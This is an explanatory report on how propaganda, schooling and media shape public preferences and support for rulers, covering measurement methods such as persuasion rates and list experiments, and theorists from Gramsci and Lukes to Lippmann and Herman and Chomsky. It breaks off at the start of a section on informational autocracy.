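# How propaganda and cultural institutions shape populations' preferences to support power

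## What it means to shape preferences, and how it is measured

Propaganda is organised communication meant to bring an audience's views or conduct into line with the sender's aims. Governments, parties, churches and armies have practised it through newspapers, broadcasts, schoolbooks, films and ceremonies. Thinkers have long held that rulers can use these means to get people to want the order they live under. That claim is hard to test because researchers cannot directly observe what people want. They can mostly record only conduct, such as votes, survey answers and attendance.

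Suppose a woman stays home during one year's national-day parade, watches state television for a year, and then goes to the next parade and cheers the president. What has changed in her?

When a woman comes to support a president, the change may be in her beliefs about what is true or in her preferences, meaning what she wants or ranks higher. Suppose she now thinks the president ended the fuel shortage. If she wanted fuel last year too and would have backed anyone who supplied it, only her beliefs have changed. Suppose instead that she has learned no new fact about the president, but she used to rank a free press above national greatness and now ranks them the other way round. Her preferences have changed. This second kind of change most concerns writers on hegemony, the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci's term for rule that rests on the consent of the ruled, won through culture and civil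 institutions and backed by force.

She may also think and want exactly what she did before, and have changed only her public behaviour. People can fake expressed support, such as cheering. Scholars call it preference falsification when someone under pressure states a preference she does not privately hold. Or she may have changed her mind about other people. If she now thinks that nearly everyone in town adores the president, staying away looks lonely or risky, whatever her own opinion of him.

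Each of these requires different evidence. To measure beliefs, researchers can ask factual questions, preferably with a small payment for correct answers, and check whether giving people the true figure undoes the effect. A change in what people want is harder to measure because it requires finding two groups who agree about the facts but still choose differently. To test whether public support is sincere, researchers compare what people tell an interviewer with what they say when nobody can trace the answer to them. To measure beliefs about what others think, they ask people to guess how many of their neighbours support the president, then compare the guesses with the neighbours' own private answers.

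Political behaviour may depend heavily on people's beliefs about what others know and think, which are easy to overlook. Larreguy and Marshall (2019), in *The Incentives and Effects of Independent and Government-Controlled Media*, a review of research on developing countries, describe a broadcast as a public signal because listeners know that others have probably heard it too. People often need common knowledge before they act together, meaning that everyone knows something, everyone knows that others know it, and so on. In a coordinated set of trials in six developing countries, researchers gave voters facts about incumbents' performance by leaflet, text message or local screening, and found limited effects on recall, beliefs or votes. But in Brazil and Mexico, where local radio or television carried news of mayors' misconduct, voters punished the mayors. One possible explanation is that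 a radio report tells a voter about the mayor and also lets her infer that her neighbours know, which a leaflet does not. But people may simply trust radio more, or more of them may hear it, and the comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations. Larreguy and Marshall add that private opinion and collective action can in principle diverge, since a report could raise each listener's opinion of one candidate and still rally them all around another.

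### What counts as propaganda

The word "propaganda" comes from the Catholic Church. In the late sixteenth century Pope Gregory XIII set up a commission of cardinals to spread Catholicism in non-Catholic countries, and in 1622 Gregory XV made it permanent as the *Congregatio de propaganda fide*, the Congregation for the Propagation of the Faith. The historian David Welch traces in *Power of Persuasion* (1999) how people came to use the word for any organisation that spread a doctrine, then for the doctrine, and finally for the methods of spreading it. The American Historical Association's *What Is Propaganda?* (1944), a pamphlet for American soldiers, dates the word's common use in the United States only to 1914.

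By then the First World War had begun, and it gave the word its bad name. *Propaganda* (Badsey, 2014) describes it as the first war in which governments deliberately built organisations to direct propaganda at enemies, allies, neutrals and their own populations. Britain's first such body, the secret "Wellington House", supported so many private authors and local groups that historians often cannot tell which books and pamphlets had official backing. The British thought such organisations had no place in a peacetime democracy and closed them within months of the armistice. Public mistrust lasted longer, because people had learned that patriotic slogans had hidden conditions at the front and that some atrocity stories were invented. One British official of the 1920s, quoted by Welch, called propaganda "a good word gone wrong". In the Second World War, when the government tried to tell the public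 about Nazi concentration camps, many people dismissed the reports as propaganda.

Some writers tried to restore a neutral meaning to the word "propaganda". In *Propaganda* (1928), the American public-relations adviser Edward Bernays defined it as a sustained effort to create or shape events to influence how the public relates to an enterprise, idea or group. He classed four of the eight important stories on one day's *New York Times* front page as propaganda, including a State Department release on China and a report on American living standards by Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce. He did not claim that any of them was false. The American Historical Association pamphlet likewise reports that experts agree the term cannot be limited to bad ends or deceitful methods, citing the US Surgeon General's campaign against venereal disease as an example. This report uses the word in that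 neutral sense, so propaganda may be true or false, open or concealed, emotional or reasoned.

One narrower definition, from 1943, which a list compiled at the University of Illinois attributes to Henderson, requires that the propagandist get the desired response before the target "can deliberate freely". This settles by definition whether audiences weigh what they hear, which is a large part of what is in dispute and should be left to evidence.

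The line between propaganda and education is less clear. In *The Theory of Political Propaganda*, the political scientist Harold Lasswell (1927) called propaganda "the management of collective attitudes by the manipulation of significant symbols" and distinguished it from education by what the audience acquires. He held that education passes on techniques, such as spelling, playing the piano or working a lathe, while propaganda creates attitudes, meaning tendencies to value things in a certain way. Welch distinguishes the two by purpose, arguing that education is meant to open students' minds, while propaganda promotes one point of view and closes off other options. The two tests can give different answers. A teacher who gets pupils to value open argument is a propagandist by Lasswell's test, because she is creating an attitude, but an educator by Welch's. Both tests class a lesson in love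 of the leader as propaganda, even if it takes place in a school and every sentence in it is true.

Advertising overlaps with propaganda. For Lasswell, advertising is paid publicity, which a propagandist may or may not use. A soap advertisement aims at a sale, whereas a government's paid poster for war bonds is both advertising and propaganda. Bernays would have counted the soap advertisement as propaganda too. The American Historical Association pamphlet distinguishes propaganda from force and bribery because propaganda works by suggestion and persuasion. If the woman at the parade cheers because her employer gave her the day off and a food parcel, propaganda is not the cause. The distinction between propaganda and force is less clear when the message reminds people what the police can do.

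### How researchers isolate an effect

Surveys will usually show that viewers of the president's channel like the president, but this doesn't prove that the channel made them like him. Larreguy and Marshall illustrate the difficulty with a Mexican study that interviewed the same voters several times around the 2000 presidential election. Exposure to news channels that favoured a candidate was associated with more enthusiasm for him and more reported votes for him. But a voter who warms to a candidate for some other reason may then switch to his channel, and people may misreport their vote, especially once they know who won. So researchers need ways to stop people sorting themselves into audiences and to get honest answers.

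Researchers can estimate the effect of broadcasts by comparing otherwise similar places with and without a radio or television signal. Terrain keeps signals from reaching some towns, and engineers' formulas predict which ones from the transmitter's position and power and the land in between. This is a natural experiment, a study that uses an accident of geography, timing or policy to compare people exposed to something with similar people who were not. Suppose a government radio station reaches the towns on the near side of a ridge, but the ridge mostly blocks it on the far side. At the next election, 45% of people on the near side vote for the ruling party, compared with 41% on the far side. The main weakness is that this comparison measures the effect of access to a whole channel. Many people who can receive the station never listen, so the gap between the towns usually understates the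 effect of listening. Those who do listen hear football, music and serials as well as news, so researchers can't tell which of these changed votes.

Researchers can study how schooling shapes preferences by comparing birth cohorts who were young enough to be taught a new curriculum with those who had just left school. In a hypothetical case, a ministry introduces a patriotic textbook in 2004, which children born in 1990 study and children born in 1985 do not. In 2020, 58% of the younger group and 51% of the older group say they trust the government. The textbook may not explain this gap, because the groups differ in other ways. The younger group is younger when surveyed and may have entered work during a boom. Ministries also tend to change textbooks when much else in politics is changing. The comparison is much stronger when provinces adopt the book in different years, because researchers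 can then compare people of the same age who did and did not study it.

Randomised exposure removes sorting because chance decides who gets the message. Suppose a lottery gives 500 of 1,000 households a free subscription to the government newspaper, and three months later 52% of the winners and 47% of the losers approve of the government. In a real study that Larreguy and Marshall review, researchers varied which partisan talk radio passengers heard on commuter buses in Ghana. The newspaper lottery cannot show who would have chosen to read the paper without it, though outside experiments that choice determines who gets the message. Experimental exposure also tends to be small and brief compared with twenty years of state television. And if the winners are scattered households, they have little reason to think their neighbours are reading the same thing, so the test leaves out the common knowledge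 that a real broadcast creates.

A list experiment estimates support for a leader without asking people directly, so they have less reason to lie. Half the respondents see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with; the other half see the same four plus "I support the president". If the averages are 2.1 and 2.8, about 70% support him. Researchers can compare that 70% with the share who say yes to a direct question, and a large gap suggests that people are falsifying their direct answers. The main weakness is that the estimate is imprecise. With 500 people in each half and answers that typically vary by about one statement, the 70% has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, compared with about 3 for a direct question put to the same 1,000 people. The method also fails to protect the privacy of anyone who agrees with all five statements, because a count of five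 shows that she supports the president.

A list experiment can be added to any of the other three designs, and the combination is about as close as these methods come to the woman's private opinion. Attitudes can only be inferred from signs, as Lasswell pointed out in 1927.

### The persuasion rate

Studies with such different set-ups are hard to compare. A 4-point gap in support might mean that a message moved nearly everyone who heard it, or that nearly everyone heard it and few cared. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, a review of field evidence on consumers, voters, donors and investors, therefore convert results where they can into a persuasion rate: the share of those not already convinced whom a message moves to the intended act or view, among those it reaches. In symbols,

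f = (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

Here y is the share who support the ruler, e is the share exposed to the message, T and C are the areas with and without the signal, and y0 is the share who would support the ruler if there were no message.

In a hypothetical version of the ridge example, 60% of people on the near side listen to the station, as do 20% on the far side, where reception is poor. Support is 45% on the near side and 41% on the far side. The 4-point gap in support divided by the 40-point gap in exposure is 0.10, so going from no listeners to all listeners would add 10 points. The far side's 20% exposure accounts for 2 points of its support, so y0 is 39%. That leaves 61% of people to convince, so f is 0.10/0.61, or about 16%.

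The two divisions can change the picture a great deal. DellaVigna and Gentzkow imagine a mailing that raises turnout by a single percentage point, which sounds feeble. If only 10% of the target group received it and 80% would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate is 50%. Among real studies, free subscriptions to *The Washington Post* shifted the reported Democratic vote by 11.2 points, and the arrival of Fox News on local cable systems shifted the Republican vote share by about 0.4, a 28-fold difference. The persuasion rates are about 20% and 11.6%. (The simple formula would give Fox News about 25%. Vote shares need a longer expression, because a message can change who turns out as well as whom they choose.)

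A rate of 16% is still an average for one message, one audience and one moment, and DellaVigna and Gentzkow say explicitly that the rate is not fixed. When nobody knows how many people saw the message, they assume that everyone did, which makes the result a lower bound. The formula also subtracts the people the message repels from those it persuades. If the station wins over 15 listeners in a hundred and drives away 5, the rate is the same as if it had won over 10 and driven away none.

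The measured rate of persuasion also depends on the choice of denominator. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (Jun and Lee, 2024) separates a forward rate, which leaves out "preaching to the converted", from a backward rate, which leaves out "talking to a brick wall". Suppose that, of 100 listeners near the ridge, 39 would have supported the ruler anyway, the station persuaded 10, and 51 remained unpersuaded, and that the station repelled nobody. The forward rate is 10 out of the 61 who would not otherwise have supported him, or 16%. The backward rate is 10 out of the 49 who ended up as supporters, or about 20%. The backward rate is the relevant one for measuring how much of a ruler's present support is due to his radio station.

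Neither rate shows what changed in those 10 people's minds. They may have come to believe that the ruler is competent, come to want what he offers, grown afraid to say otherwise, or decided that everyone else supported him. The rates are calculated from exposure and conduct, which would be the same in all four cases. In the *Washington Post* experiment, for example, the persuasion rate was one of the highest in the review, yet the researchers found no significant effect on readers' political knowledge or attitudes. With about a thousand participants, they could have missed a modest change, but the persuasion rate would not have helped them detect it.

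DellaVigna and Gentzkow sort theories of persuasion into belief-based and preference-based ones, whose differing predictions can help show how a message works. If messages work through beliefs, they should have the most effect on people who know least, and surprising sources should persuade more than predictable ones. Consistent with this, advertisements for a new yogurt influenced households that had never bought it about as much as a 10-cent price cut, but had perhaps a fifth of that effect on households that had. If messages work through preferences, they should be able to influence people without informing them. A South African lender found that a photograph of an attractive woman on its mailings raised loan applications about as much as cutting the monthly interest rate by two percentage points. But DellaVigna and Gentzkow acknowledge that the two explanations can be hard to separate,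 since an uninformative picture can draw attention to the informative text beside it or be taken as a sign of quality.

These examples concern yogurt and loans, where people have little reason to fake a preference. They have more reason to fake loyalty to a ruler, but the two-way sorting has no separate category for pressure. In one field experiment covered by the review, fund-raisers gave some households a day's notice of their visit, and the share of people at home fell by 10% to 25%. When the notice included a do-not-disturb box to tick, giving fell by 30%. DellaVigna and Gentzkow classify this as an effect on preferences, but people who go out to avoid being asked have hardly come to want to give. They are reacting to pressure, much like the woman at the parade who cheers because someone may be watching.

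## The view that power makes people want what serves it

A woman who cheers for the president at a parade may do so out of sincere support rather than fear of being watched. She may want this president and this social order because the people who benefit from the order have spent years teaching her to. A line of mostly Marxist writers holds that modern rule rests largely on wants of this kind. They start from Marx and Engels's remark in the 1840s that the class that owns the means of material production also controls the production of ideas, so its ideas become the ruling ideas of the age.

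### Gramsci on consent

Gramsci came to the question by trying to explain why revolutionaries had taken power in Russia in 1917 while risings and factory occupations in Germany and Italy failed. In *Selections from the Prison Notebooks*, an English edition of notes he wrote in a Fascist jail, Gramsci (1971) answers by contrasting Russia with Western Europe, in passages that Anderson, in *The Antinomies of Antonio Gramsci*, calls the most celebrated in the notebooks. In Russia, he argues, the state was nearly everything and organised life outside it was thin, so whoever took the state took the country. In Western Europe the state was only the outer defence of the existing order. Behind it was civil society, meaning the churches, schools, newspapers, clubs and associations through which people learn what is normal. Revolutionaries who captured the ministries there would still face a population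 that thought private ownership of factories was ordinary.

Antonio Gramsci used the Catholic Church as one example of how institutions win consent. In a passage that the political theorist Steven Lukes (2005) quotes in *Power*, Gramsci argues that a church keeps its faithful by tirelessly repeating the same arguments and by maintaining a hierarchy of intellectuals who give the faith the dignity of thought. The Church suffered enormous losses when the French Revolution broke its link with its people. Schools and newspapers win consent in much the same way, by repeating daily assumptions that nobody argues for.

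The result is what Gramsci called "common sense", the unexamined mixture of proverbs, religion and inherited opinion that people think with. He found it fragmentary and incoherent. It can also conflict with what people do. A miner may say that the owner earned his profits and then go on strike against him a week later. Gramsci thought that in such cases people borrow their words from the ruling group, while their conduct occasionally shows a view of the world that is their own.

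Gramsci also held that a leading class can keep the consent of those it leads only if it takes account of their interests and makes real economic sacrifices for them, though never so large that it gives up its hold on the economy. Without such sacrifices, the lessons taught in school would clash too badly with what people experience at work. The political scientist Adam Przeworski, whose reading of Gramsci is set out by Lukes, treats these concessions as central. He argues that a few people can be mistaken about their interests, but "delusions cannot be perpetuated on a mass scale". On his account, workers consent when they act as if they could improve their condition under capitalism, and within limits they can.

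If Przeworski is right, nobody has reshaped what the workers want. They wanted higher pay all along, and they are getting some of it. Other readers take Gramsci to mean a state of mind, but he left unclear whether it is a deep sense of obligation to the existing order or only an uneasy feeling that the order is unjust but nothing else would work. Gramsci set out to explain why Western workers did not revolt, but their not revolting is consistent with all of these readings, so it cannot show by itself that schools and churches had changed what they wanted.

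### Entertainment and schooling

Gramsci said relatively little about entertainment. *The Culture Industry* (Adorno and Horkheimer, 1944), a chapter by two German philosophers exiled in America, describes films, radio and magazines as a single system, "uniform as a whole and in every part". Their drafts used the phrase "mass culture", which they dropped because it suggests that the masses create this culture. They believed that firms make it and largely determine what the masses learn to enjoy. In their view, a film can have this effect without a political message. It is enough that every film resembles the last, so that audiences stop expecting anything different, and that an evening's entertainment has the same rhythm as a day's work. Studios reply that they give the public what it wants, but Adorno and Horkheimer reject this defence because they think the system produces the public's taste.

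Their colleague Herbert Marcuse (1964), in *One-Dimensional Man*, extended the argument to prosperity in general and described life in rich industrial countries as a comfortable and democratic "unfreedom". He called needs false when particular social interests impose them on people to hold them down, and when they keep toil, aggressiveness and injustice going. Marcuse counted among them most of the prevailing needs to relax, to have fun and to consume as the advertisements suggest. He accepted that satisfying these needs feels good, but argued that the pleasure stops people from noticing what is wrong with the society that provides it. He held that individuals must ultimately decide for themselves which needs are false, but only once they are free to give their own answer. He could therefore discount the opinions of people who said they were content, and it is hard to see what opinion would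 have counted as evidence against his view.

The French philosopher Louis Althusser argued in *Ideology and Ideological State Apparatuses* (1970) that a society will soon stop producing if it fails to renew the conditions of its production. It must replace worn-out machines, and also replace workers with new ones who have the skills and will take orders. Police, courts, prisons and the army, which Althusser called the repressive state apparatus, can compel some obedience. He thought that workers are formed mainly by "ideological state apparatuses" such as churches, families, newspapers and above all schools, which had replaced the Church as the leading one. No other institution has nearly every child for most of the day over so many years. Along with spelling and arithmetic, pupils learn to be punctual and to do as the person in charge tells them.

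Althusser also redefined "ideology", locating it in practices and rituals more than in ideas. A person kneels, salutes or stands for the anthem, and the conviction follows the act. On this account, going to the parade year after year may be how the woman becomes a supporter, as well as how she shows support. However, Althusser asserted the dominance of the school more than he demonstrated it. Montag (2025) lists this claim among those the essay under-explains and adds that readers have systematically overlooked it.

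The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu offered a more specific account of what schools do. Children of educated parents arrive with the vocabulary, manners and references that teachers reward. The teacher sees talent, the school certifies it with a diploma, and the child's inherited advantage looks earned. A classmate who fails may conclude that she was not clever enough. As Lukes summarises the argument, people with credentials nearly monopolise the institutions that officially rank everyone, so they can impose the scale of values that most favours what they have to offer. Bourdieu denied that deliberate propaganda produces this result. Teachers mostly believe that they are rewarding merit. In his account, schools support the social order without anyone organising a message, which makes the account harder to test than a claim about a broadcast, which has a start date and a transmitter.

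Bourdieu also held that people absorb such lessons into their bodies, as ways of standing and speaking that conscious argument barely changes. Lukes doubts this. He questions whether the "inscription" of social structure in bodies is more than a suggestive metaphor, and thinks decades of feminism have probably changed how young women hold and use their bodies. If so, argument and politics can change these dispositions more readily than Bourdieu supposed.

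### Three dimensions of power

These writers describe a kind of power that leaves little evidence, and in the 1950s and 1960s American political scientists disputed whether anyone could study it. Robert Dahl had investigated who ruled New Haven, Connecticut, by recording who won and who lost in decisions about urban redevelopment, schools and party nominations. He found that different people prevailed on different issues and concluded that no single elite ran the city. His critics Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied that powerful people can also keep a question from reaching a decision. Lukes, in the first edition of his book in 1974, argued that both sides had missed the most effective use of power, which is to prevent people from forming grievances. He called Dahl's view of power one-dimensional, Bachrach and Baratz's two-dimensional and his own three-dimensional.

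Air pollution in the steel town of Gary, Indiana, can illustrate all three. If the council had debated a clean-air ordinance in 1950 and voted it down after US Steel lobbied against it, Dahl's method would have counted this as a win for the company. Now suppose that some residents want an ordinance, but no councillor will propose one because US Steel built the town and everyone can guess that it would object. The company has won without a vote, and a researcher who studies only votes will miss it. Finally, imagine a steelworker who coughs all winter but has never thought of the smoke as something anyone could change, or who welcomes it as a sign that the mills are busy. He has no complaint to keep off the agenda, but Lukes would say that power may still be at work if the company or the institutions around it have helped to form his outlook.

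Lukes treats Matthew Crenson's historical study *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) as a model. It compares Gary with neighbouring East Chicago, which had similar pollution and a similar population. East Chicago acted against air pollution in 1949, but Gary did not until 1962. Gary had one dominant steel company and a strong party organisation, while East Chicago had several steel companies and no strong party. One campaigner in Gary remembered company executives agreeing that air pollution was terrible, patting him on the head and doing nothing either way. Crenson also drew on interviews with political leaders in 51 cities and found that air pollution tended not to become a prominent political issue where industry had a reputation for power.

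Lukes values the study because it provides two things that any claim of hidden power needs: a reason to think that people would have acted differently without that power, and a mechanism by which it worked. East Chicago did act differently, and few people would choose to breathe poison if they could have clean air without losing their jobs. The mechanism was the company's reputation and its deliberate silence. But Lukes himself places the study on the border between keeping issues off the agenda and preventing grievances. The campaigners in Gary clearly had a grievance, and the interviews, which were with leaders, show that pollution was missing from city politics but not whether other residents thought about it.

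*Lukes on power* (2010) argues that the word "dimensions" misleadingly suggests quantities that vary independently, and proposes the image of tools in a toolkit instead. The toolkit image fits Gary well enough. A company that can keep an issue off the agenda for a decade may not need to shape anyone's wants, and if it keeps the issue off long enough, people may stop thinking about it.

### Looking for consent in a coal valley

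Lukes recommends testing whether agreement is genuine by watching what people do when control weakens, an idea he takes from Gramsci's remarks on the Church. He cites the Czechs' response to the loosening of Communist rule in 1968 and the Indian caste system, which outsiders have often assumed everyone accepted. Low castes often adopted Brahmin customs to raise their status, although the rules forbade it. This could be read as acceptance of the hierarchy, so Lukes puts more weight on the mass conversions of Untouchables to Islam, Christianity and Buddhism, religions that proclaimed equality.

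John Gaventa's *Power and Powerlessness* (1982) is the main attempt to study prevented grievances in one place over a long period. It covers the Clear Fork Valley, a coal-mining district on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee. A British-owned company, the American Association, held most of the valley's land and coal, while the residents were very poor. Gaventa asked why the valley was so quiet when one would expect upheaval.

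Gaventa used historical records and interviews to compare the valley at different times over about a century, from independent farming through the company's arrival and the growth of coal. If people are quiet because they are content, they should become restless when their lives get worse, but if they are quiet because of the company's power, they should become restless when its hold loosens, even if they are no poorer than before. Gaventa argued that the second pattern fitted better. He also proposed that open defeats can lead to silence because people who lose often enough stop trying, and people who have stopped trying are more likely to take on the views of those who beat them. He later wrote that this power, in its extreme form, can lead people to accept and even defend an unjust state of affairs.

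In *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley*, a set of conference remarks, Gaventa (2018) recalls that when he worked in the valley, many homes had pictures of Franklin Roosevelt, John Kennedy and the miners' union leader John L. Lewis on the wall. People who had fully absorbed a coal owner's outlook would not have displayed those pictures. In 2016 about 80% of voters in the four counties that the valley crosses chose Donald Trump. But over the preceding forty years, residents of the region had built two large community organisations that fought destructive mining and unequal taxation. Both grew out of research that documented who owned the land. Gaventa accepts much of the criticism made by James Scott, an anthropologist and political scientist who holds that subordinate people mostly hide their dissent from their rulers. Gaventa says that a researcher who asks only why people were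 quiet risks underestimating the resistance that was going on.

People who organised once the land research showed them who owned what, and how lightly the owners were taxed, were surely not content before. They probably wanted fair taxes already but lacked the figures or any hope of winning. The valley is therefore good evidence that a company's power can keep people quiet, but weaker evidence that it changed what they wanted. Nobody can now privately interview the farmers who first dealt with the company.

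The Czech case has a similar weakness. People who drop an official creed within months of being free to do so may never have believed it. Genuine wants should outlast the pressure that produced them, at least for a while, and fade gradually once the repetition stops. We would expect a sudden reversal from people who had been pretending, so Lukes needs evidence of what they privately thought beforehand to rule that out.

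### Who decides what people really want

The chief objection is that to call the steelworker's contentment false, a researcher must know what he would want if nobody had misled him, and the steelworker has not said. Marxists called this condition false consciousness. In 1923 the Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács "imputed" to the working class a true consciousness that was neither the sum nor the average of what actual workers thought. Dahl's ally Nelson Polsby warned that if an analyst may decide what a class's real interests are, he can accuse it of false consciousness whenever it disagrees with him. Raymond Wolfinger added that when people fail to do what a theory of their interests predicts, power may have stopped them or the theory may be wrong, and the method gives us no way to tell which.

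Scott distinguishes a thick version of false consciousness, in which people believe in the values that justify their low position, from a thin one, in which they merely think that position is inevitable. The thin version is easier to defend because it requires only that people be mistaken about what is possible, but it is then no longer a claim that anyone has changed their preferences.

Lukes first answered, in 1974, that it is up to people to identify their own real interests, choosing under conditions of "relative autonomy" and independently of whoever holds power over them. Ted Benton objected that the observer still decides which conditions count. The observer must decide how much of the company's power has to disappear before the steelworker's choice is his own, and whether it is his own if a union or a church influences him instead. If we imagine the steelworker brought up in a wholly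 different society, he might hardly be the same person.

In the revised edition, Lukes admits that he was wrong to define power as acting against someone's interests, since powerful people can also advance the interests of others. He also admits that he had ignored how far one person's interests can conflict with each other. For example, a devout Christian who refuses a life-saving operation has an interest in living and another in obeying God. Lukes no longer thinks that there is a single authoritative list of real interests. What counts as a real interest depends on the purpose and framework of the explanation, which the researcher has to justify. A study of class compromise may use material interests, while a study of secluded women may ask which basic human capabilities seclusion denies them. He keeps the phrase "false consciousness" but takes it to mean that people can be misled, without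 claiming that the observer has special access to the truth.

Lukes also denies that the idea is inherently condescending. John Stuart Mill used it in *The Subjection of Women* (1869), arguing that men wanted willing slaves and had turned "the whole force of education" to producing them. He also noted that many women saw this perfectly well. In Lukes's best modern example, the women themselves made the judgement. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum reports that members of women's groups in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh quickly stopped thinking well of traditions of deference. Lukes adds that this evidence is compelling only if the groups did not simply replace one pressure with another.

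This reply works, but its drawback is that two researchers with different frameworks can study the same contented woman and disagree about whether she is dominated. Lukes accepts this and calls power an "essentially contested" concept, meaning that disputes about it are partly moral and never end. But the objection applies to only part of the view. Whether years of schooling or television changed what the woman wants is a question about cause and effect, and a researcher can investigate it without deciding whether her new wants are false.

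The philosopher Jon Elster objects that rulers may benefit from their subjects' resignation without having caused it, so someone still has to show how it came about. He also doubts that rulers can produce such states of mind on purpose. Lukes sees no reason why they could not, and argues that institutions can shape wants without anyone intending it. He agrees that both claims need evidence.

Several findings would count against the view in a given case. If people's anonymous answers show that they already resent the order they applaud, they are pretending. If accurate facts are enough to turn them against it, they were misinformed, and power had not changed what they wanted. If their support rises and falls with wages, they are exchanging it for material gains, as Przeworski describes. The strongest evidence against the view would be that people who know the facts, have nothing to fear, and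 have lived for years away from the schools and media in question still want the old order about as much as those who stayed. A defender could always reply that the influence was too deep to wear off, or that some other power had replaced it. Lukes concedes that evidence on such matters is never conclusive, but if a defender gives that reply every time, the claim can't be tested.

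## The view that power governs by controlling what people know

The woman at the parade may cheer sincerely because the news has led her to think that this president gives her what she wants, without changing what she wants. On this view, people support those in power because someone has selected the facts that reach them. This claim is smaller than Lukes's or Marcuse's and easier to test, since it implies that many people would withdraw their support if they had the full facts.

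### The manufacture of consent

President Woodrow Wilson set up the Committee on Public Information in April 1917, days after the United States entered the First World War, and put the journalist George Creel in charge. Until 1919 its staff supplied newspapers with official news, produced posters and pamphlets, and recruited volunteers to give short patriotic talks in cinemas. Jansen (2013) recounts in *Semantic Tyranny* that two men who worked on American wartime propaganda drew opposite lessons from it. Edward Bernays was a proud member of the Committee. The journalist Walter Lippmann, who wrote leaflets for army intelligence urging German and Austrian soldiers to surrender, became one of the Committee's harshest critics. Scientific polling began only in the 1930s, so neither man could know how far the Committee had moved American opinion, and both were generalising from what they had seen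 propagandists do.

Lippmann (1922) begins *Public Opinion* with the problem that people judge events far away from them. His opening chapter, *The World Outside and the Pictures in Our Heads*, describes an island where English, French and German residents lived without a telegraph cable in 1914. When the mail steamer arrived in mid-September, they learned that their countries had been at war for over six weeks. Until then they had treated one another as neighbours, because their picture of the world was out of date. Lippmann thought that citizens of a large country are in much the same position on most public questions, which gives power to whoever supplies their picture of events.

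Officials can control what people know without lying. During the First World War, the British, American and German authorities spread the publication of a big battle's losses over a long period, so that readers would not form a single impression of them. Each list could be accurate, yet for years only insiders knew how heavy the losses at the Somme had been. Lippmann concluded that "every official is in some degree a censor", and to some degree a propagandist too, because an official who holds back facts must have some idea of what he wants the public to know. He called this work "the manufacture of consent" and considered it a very old art that psychological research and modern communications had greatly improved.

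Lippmann also thought that controlling information fails when people can judge from their own experience. French soldiers in 1917 knew far more about the war than the public did and judged their commanders by their own suffering. When another promised victory ended in bloody defeat, some mutinied. Lippmann argued that leaders have much more freedom in foreign affairs because nobody has to fight or pay before a war begins. Officials may convince a nation that higher freight rates will make the railways prosper, but shoppers will still refuse to buy a hat that has become too expensive. If he was right, selected news should help a president's reputation more in a border dispute than on the price of bread.

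Bernays borrowed Lippmann's vocabulary but used it for the opposite purpose. Lippmann saw stereotypes, the ready-made pictures through which people see the world, as obstacles to judgement, while Bernays recommended them as a great help to the public-relations adviser. Jansen compared the two men's books passage by passage. She found that Bernays quoted Lippmann's explanation of why press agents exist but left out the attack that follows, in which Lippmann calls the publicity man a censor and propagandist who answers only to his employers. Later in life, Bernays liked to say that he had put Lippmann's theory into practice.

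Bernays also claimed that men the public has never heard of form its tastes as well as suggest its ideas. This claim goes beyond Lippmann and is closer to Adorno and Horkheimer's argument about the film studios. It is weak evidence, because Bernays made his living selling the service whose power he was describing.

### Herman and Chomsky's propaganda model

The economist Edward Herman and the linguist Noam Chomsky argued in *Manufacturing Consent* (1988) that market forces, shared assumptions and self-censorship can lead a privately owned press to serve the powerful without the kind of agency Wilson's government needed to manage the news. They took their title from Lippmann's phrase. Their "propaganda model" consists of five filters that a story must pass through before it reaches a large audience.

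The first filter Herman and Chomsky describe is ownership. A national newspaper or television network costs so much that only large companies and very rich people can own one, and they expect it to make a profit and not to damage their other interests. The next filter is advertising. Most outlets earn more from advertisers than from readers, so a paper that advertisers avoid is at a disadvantage even if many people want to read it. Herman and Chomsky thought this had weakened the working-class press.

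Sourcing is the third filter. Reporters need a steady supply of cheap and credible news, which ministries, police forces and large companies provide through briefings and press releases. A reporter who offends these sources may lose access to them, while a small protest group has no press office and is easy to ignore. The fourth filter is flak, Herman and Chomsky's word for organised complaints, lawsuits and threats to withdraw advertising. Flak costs money to deal with, and an editor who has faced it once may drop the next such story without being pressured. The last filter was anti-communism. A common enemy gave editors a reason to accept accusations against communist states on thin evidence and to treat critics at home as sympathisers. Chomsky later argued that the "war on terror" had taken over this role.

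None of this requires a conspiracy, because editors can hire and keep reporters whose judgement they consider sound, and those reporters can believe everything they write.

*Government control of the media* (Gehlbach and Sonin, 2014) presents a formal model in which large advertising markets reduce bias in both state and private media, but also give the government more reason to nationalise private outlets. An obvious reason bias falls is that slanted news drives viewers away, and each lost viewer costs more when advertisers pay well. This argument and Herman and Chomsky's argument that advertising makes news more favourable to power may both be right, since Gehlbach and Sonin are concerned with bias towards a government, and Herman and Chomsky largely with bias towards business and the foreign policy that business favours.

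Herman and Chomsky tested their model by comparing news coverage of similar events with different political implications. In October 1984, Polish secret policemen murdered Jerzy Popieluszko, a popular priest who supported the Solidarity trade union. Herman and Chomsky compared coverage of his murder with coverage of the murders of a hundred priests, nuns and other religious workers in Latin America, mostly in countries friendly to the United States. *The New York Times* ran 78 articles about Popieluszko and 57 about the other hundred victims combined.

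Some of this gap has innocent explanations. The Polish government put the killers on trial, which gave reporters more events to cover, and one murder is a simpler story than a hundred. But the hundred victims included Óscar Romero, the Archbishop of San Salvador, whom a gunman shot while he was saying mass in 1980. Romero was at least as prominent as Popieluszko, yet the paper ran only 16 articles about him.

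Critics objected that Herman and Chomsky had measured what newspapers printed and not how it affected readers. Herman and Chomsky replied that their model described how the media behave, and that they had never claimed to measure the media's effects on the public. The reply is a fair defence of the model, but it also means the model can't be used to show that people support power because of what they read. One subscriber could have read all 78 articles and remained indifferent to Poland, and another could have skipped the 57 and learned about El Salvador at church.

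### Informational autocracy

Research on autocracies has come closer to linking selective news coverage to public support. In *Informational Autocrats*, Guriev and Treisman (2019) argue that many recent autocrats rule mainly by convincing citizens that they are competent, and use little open terror. Their examples include Lee Kuan Yew in Singapore, Alberto Fujimori in Peru, Hugo Chávez in Venezuela and Vladimir Putin up to the time of the study. They contrast these leaders with Hitler and Stalin, who tried to remake their subjects' goals and values.

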